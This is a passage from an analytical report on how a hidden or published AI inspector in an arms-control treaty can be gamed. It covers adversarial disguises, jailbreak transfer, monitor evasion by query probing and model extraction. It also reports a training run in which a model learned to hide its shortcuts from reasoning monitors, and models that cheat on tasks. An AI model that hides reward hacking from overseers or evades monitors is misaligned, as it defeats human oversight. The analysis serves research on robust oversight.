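These results look more favorable to secrecy than those of Ghalme and colleagues, mainly because the regulator resets the pass mark for an uninformed bank, while the optimistic firm doesn't reset its threshold. The designer of the hidden flag could cut the errors from 200 to 50 by moving the real flag from 0.3 to 0.35, if the designer knew that parties would guess 0.35. However, in Leitner and Williams's model, the bank can't change the regulator's estimate and can only pick assets that the regulator overrates. A state that can rewrite its logs until the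 score falls has more options, which the theorem in favor of secrecy doesn't cover.

### Publishing the odds but not the draw

A designer can also publish everything except the outcome of a random draw. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* shows that when each case is described by a single number, the most efficient rule may have to be random. Efficiency here means accuracy minus the effort that qualified parties spend on gaming. The best rule changes the chance of acceptance so gradually that altering a record is never worth the effort.

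In the flag example, suppose the chance of a flag rises evenly from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at a score of 0.6. Lowering a score by 0.1 then improves the chance of a clean verdict by at most 50 percentage points. That improvement is worth at most 1 unit and takes 1 unit of effort, so the party gains nothing. On average, 25 violations pass and the inspector flags 25 honest records. A fixed threshold of 0.35 also produces 50 errors, all of them missed violations, but honest parties spend about 110 units of effort getting under it, compared with none under the random rule.

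Once the records are in, the inspector has an incentive to abandon its random rule. Since nobody has disguised anything, every score is true, and the inspector could get every verdict right by quietly applying a fixed threshold of 0.5. If the parties expect this, they go back to disguising their records, and 200 violations go undetected. *The Role of Randomness and Noise* proves that every random rule that is more accurate than all the fixed ones creates this incentive. It suggests making the inspector's data noisier instead, since withholding information from an inspector is easier than making it ignore information it has. For example, an inspector that receives only blurred power readings cannot later decide to use the sharp ones.

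Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the idea to records with many features. The designer commits to a set of models and draws one at random for each decision. The parties know the models and the probability of each, but not which one will be drawn. The best random rule does at least as well as the best fixed one, because always drawing the same model is one of the options.

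For an even mixture of two models, Geary and Gouk describe how the uncertainty discourages gaming:

- *Dilution:* a party that could fool either model, but not both at once, has to choose one and passes half the time.
- *Deterrence:* if a half chance of passing is not worth the effort, the party does not try.
- *Settling:* a party that already passes one of the models without any disguise may accept those odds and not bother to fool the other.

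These effects also work against honest parties who would have had to adjust their records to pass. A mixture outperforms the average of its two members when most of the parties it discourages are violators. It beats the best fixed rule only if this gain also exceeds the two members' average shortfall from that rule. The designer therefore wants accurate models that a party would have to fool in different ways.

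In tests on three public datasets, covering card fraud, credit and houses, mixtures of two decision trees (simple flowcharts of questions about a case) improved accuracy under gaming by up to 0.13, 0.08 and 0.15. The gains appeared only when gaming was moderately difficult. When it was very easy, both the mixture and the best single tree did no better than chance, and adding more trees did little to help. This is discouraging for an inspector whose weights are published, because a party that can use the weights to calculate disguises may find it easy to fool both models.

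Geary and Gouk also tried hiding a single fixed tree. At first it did at least as well as the mixture, and much better on two datasets. But the simulated parties shared their verdicts, and on the fraud data the hidden tree lost its advantage within 100 reports, even though 5% of the reports were wrong. The mixture kept most of its advantage over fixed trees, because a party that knows the exact odds still can't predict the next draw. Ghalme and colleagues had found that secrecy did the most harm when customers knew least, but the firm in their study used a rule built for informed customers, whereas Geary and Gouk chose their hidden tree to suit parties who didn't know it.

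A mixture works only if the designer really draws as announced, so the parties would need a protocol that lets them check the randomness.

### Revealing the draw

Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, seem to contradict this. They recommend that the decision-maker draw a rule at random and show it to the party before the party submits anything. They rely on an earlier proof that hiding the draw can leave the decision-maker with linear regret, meaning its excess mistakes over the best fixed rule keep growing in proportion to the number of cases. Showing the draw makes it possible to avoid linear regret.

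The results disagree because they rest on different assumptions about what the designer knows and who picks the cases. Geary and Gouk assume a designer who has a sample of the population and knows how hard each change is before choosing a mixture. Hutton and colleagues assume a decision-maker who has to learn as it goes, while an adversary who has seen the odds picks each case. Both results can be right, because a proof about the worst sequence of cases does not rule out gains on ordinary data. An inspector facing one determined state is probably closer to the adversarial setting.

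Hutton and colleagues also show that randomization helps mainly in the short run. Let d be the number of mistakes the best learner could be forced to make if nobody gamed their records, and let Δ be the largest number of other records a party can turn its own into. Beyond about dΔ² cases, no random method can get below a limit on the order of dΔ mistakes, the same limit that applies to methods without randomness. With d = 10 and Δ = 100, this happens after about 100,000 cases. Over the first 1,000 cases, ignoring constant factors, their random method makes about 200 mistakes, while a method without randomness could be wrong nearly every time.

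In one version of the method, the decision-maker occasionally announces that everyone will pass. Nobody then has a reason to disguise anything, so the decision-maker sees true records and can discard the candidate rules that misjudge them. With 1,000 candidate rules and 1,000 cases, it would make this announcement about 8% of the time. An arms-control inspector could hardly do the same, because a violator would wait for the announcement and then submit the forbidden run. In the theory, passing that run counts as one mistake among many, although it might be the only one that matters for a treaty.

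### How often to inspect

In most classification models, getting caught is no worse than failing to get a favorable verdict. Inspection games add a penalty for getting caught, and game theorists have applied them to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. *Timely inspection and deterrence* gives the usual test for deterrence, which is whether the inspected party expects to gain less from a violation than from behaving legally.

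Let a be the probability that the inspector examines a record and d the probability that it detects a violation when it does. An undetected violation gains the party g, a detected one loses it b, and compliance is worth 0. The expected payoff from a violation is

(1 − ad) × g − ad × b.

This is zero or less when

ad ≥ g / (g + b).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the product ad must reach 0.2. With a penalty of only 1, it must reach 0.5. The required inspection rates are:

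| Detection probability | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 67% | no rate deters |
| 0.15 | no rate deters | no rate deters |

The bank in the stress-test model follows the same formula. With the same stakes, it gives up the risky asset once its chance of failing the test exceeds 20%. Fear of a wrong verdict can therefore deter an honest party from useful activity, just as fear of being caught deters a cheat.

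The required inspection rate depends on the probability of detecting the best disguise the violator can find. An inspector that catches 96% of staged violations would need to read only 21% of records if real violations were no better disguised. But if B's engineers have used their private copy to find a disguise that passes 85% of the time, the detection probability is 0.15, and B gains by cheating even if the inspector reads every record. Running a deterministic model again on the same record does not help. Choosing randomly between two models might, since a disguise that fools only one of them would be caught about half the time, which is enough if the inspector reads 40% of the records.

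The size of the gain matters as much. If a secret training run is worth 16 to a state and the penalty is still 4, the product has to reach 0.8. For a run that might decide a military rivalry, the treaty may have no penalty large enough to deter cheating.

How the inspector schedules its visits also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector with a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, facing a party that can count them. Suppose there are 3 visits in 12 months, detection is certain, and the party plans one violation with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4. Because the party can wait until the visits run out, its expected profit under von Stengel's formulas is about 0.22, even though the average inspection rate is 25%. An independent draw each month with a 20% chance of a visit would remove that profit with only 2.4 visits a year on average,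 because the party could not use past visits to predict future ones. The number of visits in a given year would then be unpredictable, which is a smaller problem for software than for a team of human inspectors.

The inspector also has to stick to its schedule when nothing seems to happen. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces its strategy and commits to it. In von Stengel's version, the inspected party then behaves legally as long as visits remain. But if everyone complies, each visit looks like a waste of effort and the inspector is tempted to skip it, which is the same weakness that undermines a random flag.

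### When to announce what will be inspected

Sometimes the inspector has too few resources to deter violations everywhere. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the example of speeding drivers to work out when a school should tell students exactly what a test will cover. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated on the people who find the desired action hardest, and that students who find learning hard should know the exact requirements.

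Inspectors with limited resources can sometimes deter more violations by revealing where they will inspect. Suppose that police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and that drivers obey the speed limit only if the chance of getting caught is at least 20%. If the police patrol 10 miles at random and keep the locations secret, the chance is 10% everywhere and everyone speeds. If they announce which 10 miles they are watching, drivers slow down there. The police can do better by naming 50 miles and patrolling a random 10 of them, which raises the chance to 20% and deters speeding on half of the road. If they could watch 20 miles, they should keep the locations secret, because random patrols would then deter speeding on the whole road.

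This only partly carries over to an AI inspector. Safety on one stretch of road has some value even if drivers speed on the next, but a state that wants a single forbidden training run can move it to an unlisted site. Announcing a list makes sense if the unlisted sites, even combined, are too small to host the run.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) reports a related finding by Avenhaus and Kilgour on how an inspector should divide its effort between two parties. If each extra hour on the same party adds more to the chance of detection than the last, the inspector should put all its effort into one party chosen at random. If each extra hour adds less, it should spread its effort over both.

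### Hiding among false flags

A violator may not need to avoid being flagged if the inspector raises enough false flags. Suppose the inspector wrongly flags about 50 lawful records a year, as in the example of states A and B. If the party commits one violation that the inspector would detect 90% of the time, each flag has less than a 2% chance of being genuine. After a few years of false alarms, officials might well start to ignore the flags.

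This is a serious objection, because a flag deters nobody unless someone follows it up. The deterrence condition needs another factor, r, the share of flagged violations for which the party actually pays the penalty:

a × d × r ≥ g / (g + b).

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 4, every record read and a detection probability of 0.9, deterrence requires r to be at least 0.22. If officials pick flags at random and always establish the truth, investigating 5 of 51 flags is too few, but 12 is enough. Deterrence is therefore still possible with noise, but it requires many more investigations, most of them into honest conduct.

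The party can also deliberately create more false flags. If it files odd but lawful records until there are 500 flags a year, 12 investigations cover only 2.4% of them. The treaty could require more investigations as flags increase, or make the party bear some of the burden of each one, though this would also burden honest parties whose operations are unusual. Monitoring the total number of flags gives some protection. If errors are independent, a yearly count that averages 50 typically varies by about 7, so 20 extra flags would stand out. However, the violator may need only one extra flag, which would not stand out.

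False flags cause a different problem if they lead to penalties without a proper investigation, because compliance then no longer keeps a party safe. *Inspector Leadership* points out that avoiding false alarms is in the interest of both sides. If f is the false-flag rate and every flag brings the penalty, the condition becomes

a ≥ g / (d × (g + b) − f × b).

Suppose a strict flag detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of lawful records, while a lenient one detects 60% and wrongly flags 1%. With the same gain and penalty as before, the inspector must read 24% of the records to deter violations with the strict flag and 34% with the lenient one. For 5,000 lawful records a year, the strict flag produces about 122 false accusations at these reading rates, and the lenient one about 17.

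A lenient flag applied often is appealing because an AI inspector can read more records with little extra computation and, as with the easier stress test, honest parties have less to fear. However, the 60% detection rate has to hold against the violator's best disguise. If a party has rehearsed against the inspector's weights, making the flag even slightly more lenient may reduce detection to zero.

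## Laboratory tests of fixed models and of ensembles

Laboratory tests can estimate how likely an inspector is to detect a party's best disguise, a probability that theory cannot supply. Researchers hold a model fixed, let an attacker search for inputs that the model misjudges, and compare the model's error rates on those inputs and on ordinary ones.

### Adversarial examples and their transfer

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for image classifiers in 2013. They could make a neural network name the wrong object by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other, separately trained networks. This effect, called transfer, weakens two of the remedies for a published inspector. A disguise that B rehearses against the weights it holds may also get past a secretly updated version or an ensemble member that A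 has withheld.

Many early defenses did not last. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all meant to withstand an attacker who has the model's weights. They broke six completely and a seventh partially.

Language models have the same weakness. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to find text that made those models ignore their safety training, and some of it also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Milad Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025, tested 12 recent defenses for language models. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defense had a success rate above 90% against most of them.

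In both reviews, defenses had looked strong mainly because nobody had attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. A miss rate measured on a treaty's staged violations has the same weakness. Developers still test resistance to attack model by model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses resistance separately for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm.

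### Mistakes that nobody engineered

A party with a private copy can also collect the inspector's ordinary mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how common such mistakes are on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that have, for example, different names or a different layout. People got 91% of the originals right.

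The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. On this measure the five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

The stricter measure is better suited to inspection, because B chooses which version of a record to submit. Across the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. If a treaty's testers stage one version of each violation, they could easily conclude that the inspector recognizes that kind of violation and never see a similar version that it misses.

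About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it got right only some of the time. A consistent mistake is more useful to a cheat, because an occasional one gives B only a chance of passing, which A can reduce by running the inspector several times.

These figures can't be read directly as miss rates. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so ordinary records should cause fewer errors. But they did not tune the variants against a particular model, whereas B would.

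Accuracy also depends heavily on the type of material. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure when a family was text only, but 64% to 89% when it included images. Extra reasoning helped little with images. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3 on visual ones. An inspector that reads job logs should therefore be more reliable than one that examines photographs of a data center, and it will gain more from additional computing time.

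In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise and overlooked the detail that had changed. A cheat could exploit this kind of error, since a disguised training run is meant to look like ordinary customer traffic in all but a few details.

### Language models as judges

The nearest laboratory equivalent of an AI inspector is a language model that grades the answers of other models. In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues tested a program on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular automated test that uses such a model as its judge. The program gave the same reply to every question. After an adjustment for length, the judge preferred that reply to a strong model's real answers 86.5% of the time.

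Judges can be too lenient even when nobody is trying to fool them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) took the most accurate model from each of several companies and used its answers as the key for grading other models. Each judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. Models from the judge's own company often received some of the most inflated scores.

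B might benefit from this even without running rehearsals. If it plans its data-center work with a model from the same family as the inspector, both models may fail to recognize the same violations.

Judges do better when they are given the right answers. Kelly and colleagues also used a language model for grading, but gave it a reference answer or a marking guide for each question. A second model checked the answers marked wrong and found that only 3% might have been acceptable. An inspector reading B's registry has no reference answers, because the truth about the registry is what A wants to find out.

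### The measured Goodhart curve

Best-of-n selection means producing n drafts and submitting the one with the best score, as the party did in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how this affects the real quality of the submitted draft.

Having people judge thousands of answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then selected answers by proxy score and scored them with the gold model. As selection became more intense, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

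They measured the intensity of selection with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which indicates how far the mix of chosen drafts has moved from the mix that the party would produce without choosing. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This follows from the ranks of the drafts. If a draft outscores a share u of all possible drafts, choosing the best of n makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to be submitted. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning drafts. The logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n for these drafts, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 100, this is 4.605 − 0.990 = 3.615. With n = 5,000, it is about 7.5, so fifty times as many drafts only roughly double it.

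If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score closely followed

d × (α − β × d).

Here α sets how quickly selection improves quality at first, and β sets how quickly further selection undoes the improvement. The peak is at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Drafts (n) | Divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
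| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 | 7.52 | 2.74 | 0.86 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it with up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than one chosen after seeing all the results. Proxies that were larger or trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

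An inspector's score is the proxy, and real compliance is the gold standard. If B submits the cleanest-looking of ten drafts, that record probably is cleaner, but the cleanest-looking of 5,000 is more likely to owe its score to the inspector's errors. Regressional Goodhart cannot fully explain the fall in the gold score if these errors follow a bell curve, because the gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. The fall implies either more extreme errors or another kind of Goodhart failure.

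*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate proxy model. Output quality, as judged by GPT-4, still followed the formula the earlier study found for reinforcement learning.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 drafts for each of 128 prompts. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the highest gold score that selecting among drafts could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this law, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, improves the best attainable result by only about 40%.

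This slow growth is less discouraging for an inspector's designer than it looks, because the party's divergence also grows only logarithmically with the number of drafts it searches. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, selection stops helping the party once the divergence reaches roughly the logarithm of the amount of relevant training data, and choosing among n drafts produces a divergence of about ln n − 1. Their upper and lower bounds together suggest that ten times as much data would let an inspector withstand between three and ten times as many drafts.

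All of this concerns drafts produced without regard to the inspector. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially while barely changing the divergence. B can target its changes because it has the weights, so these curves describe B less well than they describe a party that can only submit drafts and see their scores.

### When the inspected party is an AI system

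An AI system can adapt to an inspector without planning to. Training makes rewarded behavior more common and penalized behavior rarer, so if an inspector's findings affect the reward, training will favor whatever the inspector overlooks.

Google accidentally trained a model to mention its shortcuts less often. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's full safety report. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention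 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have thought cheating had fallen by more than half. If the 26% increase refers to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar outcome from a different penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behavior. The model learned to cheat while its written reasoning described a genuine attempt at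 the problem.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks than earlier ones. However, a measured cheating rate can only include the cheating that graders recognize.

### What an ensemble could gain

Suppose five inspectors read every record, and the ensemble reports a violation if any of them flags the record. Each inspector misses 20% of crafted violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful records. If their errors are independent, all five miss only about 0.03% of crafted violations (0.2⁵). If they all miss the same cases, the ensemble still misses 20%.

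The truth is probably in between. One possibility is that 5% of crafted cases fool every member and that errors on the rest are independent, with each member still missing 20% overall:

| Members | Missed, independent errors | Missed, 5% fool everyone | Missed, identical errors | False flags, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 20% | 3.0% |
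| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 20% | 4.9% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 5.0% | 20% | 9.6% |

When ensemble members share blind spots, three members bring the miss rate close to its floor of 5%, and adding more mostly increases false flags. Five members with independent errors would falsely flag about 245 of 5,000 lawful records a year, compared with 50 for a single member.

A majority rule avoids most of these false flags. If three of the five members must flag a record and their errors are independent, the false-flag rate is about 0.001% and the miss rate is 5.8%. However, B then has to fool only three members.

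Even if the models' errors were independent, a patient search could still succeed. Suppose each disguise has a 0.03% chance (about one in 3,000) of fooling all five models. If B holds all five and makes 5,000 independent attempts in private, it has about an 80% chance of finding at least one disguise that works.

Direct tests suggest that ensembles help modestly. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles of proxy models reduced over-optimization. One of them, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles worked better when their members had separate initial training than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Even these ensembles did not eliminate over-optimization, because all the members shared some patterns of error.

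### How similar models' errors are

Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for shared company and design. This is a problem for ensemble designers, who would naturally choose the most accurate models available. Kim and colleagues also found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

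An inspector's designer mainly needs to know how often two models are wrong about the same record, which these percentages don't quite measure. If "violation" and "no violation" are the only possible verdicts, two models that are both wrong about a record necessarily agree.

*Humanity's First Exam* comes closer to answering it. The exam tested 18 models from three competing companies. In question families where at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had landed on a random question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It was answered wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three questions combined drew only 11 errors. The models' errors were clearly not independent, but they were far from identical, so an ensemble should help against ordinary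 mistakes. It may help less against crafted ones, because B would look for failures the models share.

In another test by Kim and colleagues, simulated employers each picked one of 20 language models at random to rank job applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had judged independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews, but about 20% received none. This gap shows that the models' judgments were far from independent. Part of it reflects legitimate agreement about weak applicants, so it overstates the overlap in the models' errors.

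Models also tend to give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the one-word answers that 105 models and human respondents gave for 20 everyday categories. The most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' responses on average, but only 36% of people's first responses. This measures conformity, and models that share habits of speech could still make different errors. But the result is still a reason to test for diversity directly instead of assuming that models from different brands will differ.

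### Certifying every member

Each model added to an ensemble must also be certified, which creates another chance to miss a flaw. If an examination has a 5% chance of missing a serious flaw in any one model, and these chances are independent, the chance of missing at least one in five models is about 23%.

How much a flawed member matters depends on the voting rule, and it differs for A and B. When any single flag triggers a report, a member that secretly passes B's violations does little harm as long as another member catches them, so A needs only one good inspector in the group to be protected from missed violations. B must be able to trust all five, because one member built to accuse it falsely is enough to trigger a report. If the rule required all the members to agree, these positions would be reversed.

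The easiest ensemble to certify would be five slightly different versions of one model, because much of the examination would apply to all of them. Those versions would probably also make the most similar errors. Five models with different training data and designs offer more protection, but engineers would have to examine each one almost from scratch.

### Costs, penalties and repeated play

Attackers in a laboratory can usually fail as often as they like, whereas a state that submits a bad disguise may face an investigation. A disguise that passes half the time would be alarming in a laboratory, but with the earlier gain of 1 and penalty of 4, it would not be worth using if A read every record and followed up every flag. Private rehearsal weakens this deterrent by letting B discard such disguises before submitting them.

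Disguising a real training run is also harder than altering a picture. The altered picture only has to look unchanged, but the run still has to produce a useful model, just as disguised malware still has to work. Most laboratory attacks leave out this kind of constraint, so they may exaggerate what a party can do in practice. They may also understate it, because a research team has less time and money than a state.

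Tests of a fixed model also cannot show what happens over several years. In that time, B can save its best disguise for the one run that matters, A can update the inspector, and both can learn from past verdicts even without access to the weights.

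## Experiments and bounds on what repeated verdicts reveal

If B holds the inspector's weights, it can test drafts in private without limit and learns nothing new from the official verdicts. The verdicts start to matter when B can't see the model, or holds a copy that a secret update has made obsolete, because B then has to learn about the hidden version from them.

### What a yes or no can reveal

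A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit of information. After n verdicts, B has seen one of at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of answers, so it can tell apart at most 2ⁿ possibilities. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the general form of this bound, in which outputs that total k bits allow at most 2ᵏ histories, however someone chooses the questions.

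Bisection reaches the limit. Suppose the hidden inspector flags every record whose score reaches a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1, and B can use its old copy to build a record with any score. B submits a record at 0.5. If the inspector flags it, the threshold is no higher than 0.5 and B tries 0.25 next. If not, B tries 0.75. Each verdict halves the remaining interval, so after 10 verdicts its width is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024.

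Ordinary filings reveal much less. If the inspector flags 1% of B's lawful records, B can nearly always guess the verdict in advance, so each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average. At that rate, 5,000 filings a year reveal at most about 400 bits.

Bisection is faster because about half of its records draw a flag, but in a real inspection each flag may bring an investigation. If B will accept at most r flags in n verdicts, the number of possible histories is 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 and so on, up to the term for r flags. To locate the threshold as precisely as before, B needs:

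| Flags B will risk | Verdicts needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| No limit | 10 |

If B can tolerate only one flag, it has to start from a safe score and raise it one step at a time. Letting B have a second flag removes most of this protection.

### One missed violation or a whole copy

An inspector with a billion weights of 16 bits each takes 16 billion bits to write down. A much shorter description might capture its behavior well enough, but at 400 bits a year, B would still be far from having a copy.

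B doesn't need a copy to cheat, though. If one disguise in 200 gets through, B can expect to find one after about 200 tries, even if it learns nothing else about the model. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) formalizes this difference between evading a model and copying it. The paper studies linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and flag a message when the total passes a threshold. The adversary wants a disguise that gets past the filter with as few changes as possible, and it learns only whether the filter blocked each attempt. When every feature is either present or absent, the paper proves that even working out whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-hard. But the adversary can always find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially.

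Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the word list, and the longest took about 6.5 million. More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the best possible. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search could not start because it found no change that altered the verdict.

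When the simulated spammer searched with the 1,000 most common words instead of a 23,000-word dictionary, the median number of queries for the harder filter fell from 261,000 to 25,000. With 1,000 random words it was 23,000, so the gain came from the shorter list, not from knowing which words are common. A state that has studied last year's inspector may be able to shorten its own list of changes to try.

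Copying a simple model can take even fewer queries if the model returns scores. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's online services and copied them by querying them. The copies took between 650 and 4,013 queries and matched the originals on every input tested. For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of d features into a probability, each returned probability gives one equation, so d + 1 queries are usually enough to solve for the d + 1 unknowns.

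The obvious defense was to remove the scores and return only a label. Tramèr and colleagues could still produce copies that matched the original on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Label-only attacks on deeper networks

Those early targets were small, and label-only copying of deep networks has proved much harder. In 2025, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the network's size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found a gap in the argument. In deeper networks, some neurons are almost always switched on, and an attacker may need exponentially many queries to see one switch off. This protects the exact weights more than the model's behavior, because a copy that treats such a neuron as permanently on will almost always give the same output.

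In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. Their copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The networks were small, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The attackers knew the architecture and could submit any input, including ones that look nothing like a real picture.

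Larger layers take many more queries. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports about 7 million queries to recover 238 of the 256 neurons in one layer, and about 4.9 billion to recover 26 of 64 in another. At 5,000 filings a year, 7 million queries would take B 1,400 years. Copying a large hidden inspector from its official verdicts is therefore much less likely than finding a single disguise that works.

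### Extraction campaigns in 2026

AI companies now face another kind of systematic extraction, called distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that drew more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes a larger campaign to Alibaba, involving over 151 million exchanges between May and July. CyberScoop reports that three US agencies have made similar accusations in a joint advisory.

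These accusations come from a competitor and a rival government, and the volumes are a poor guide to answer-only inspectors, because a page of text reveals far more than a one-word verdict. But a state could probe a hidden inspector using the methods described. Anthropic describes a lab that sent over 12,000 trial requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the lab then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked.

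### Telling probes from ordinary use

If A can recognize probing, it can cut B off before the search succeeds. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that the signs may be weak in any single query but build up over a window of requests. An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts so that no window looks unusual.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether a provider can detect such a campaign from the queries alone, by adding 50 coordinated simulated accounts to real chat logs. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. Monitors that looked for groups of accounts with related queries caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. When the attackers mixed in ordinary requests, only one of the three main detectors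 still worked, with a detection rate of 50% to 96%.

The attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts in these tests. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that was both powerful and reliable enough to use. When a campaign grew gradually during the weeks used to set the baseline, the best detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%. B could likewise make its filings a little stranger each year until strange filings looked normal.

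A treaty has few parties, so A knows whom to watch, but B can still hide some probes among its lawful records. Khilar derives a square-root law for this. If a share p of n ordinary queries already falls in the region the attacker wants to explore, and the monitor may raise false alarms with probability α, the attacker can add about

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

more before the monitor can be expected to notice. With 5,000 filings, 1% of them already near the threshold and a 1% false-alarm rate, B could add roughly 20. That is twice as many as bisection needs.

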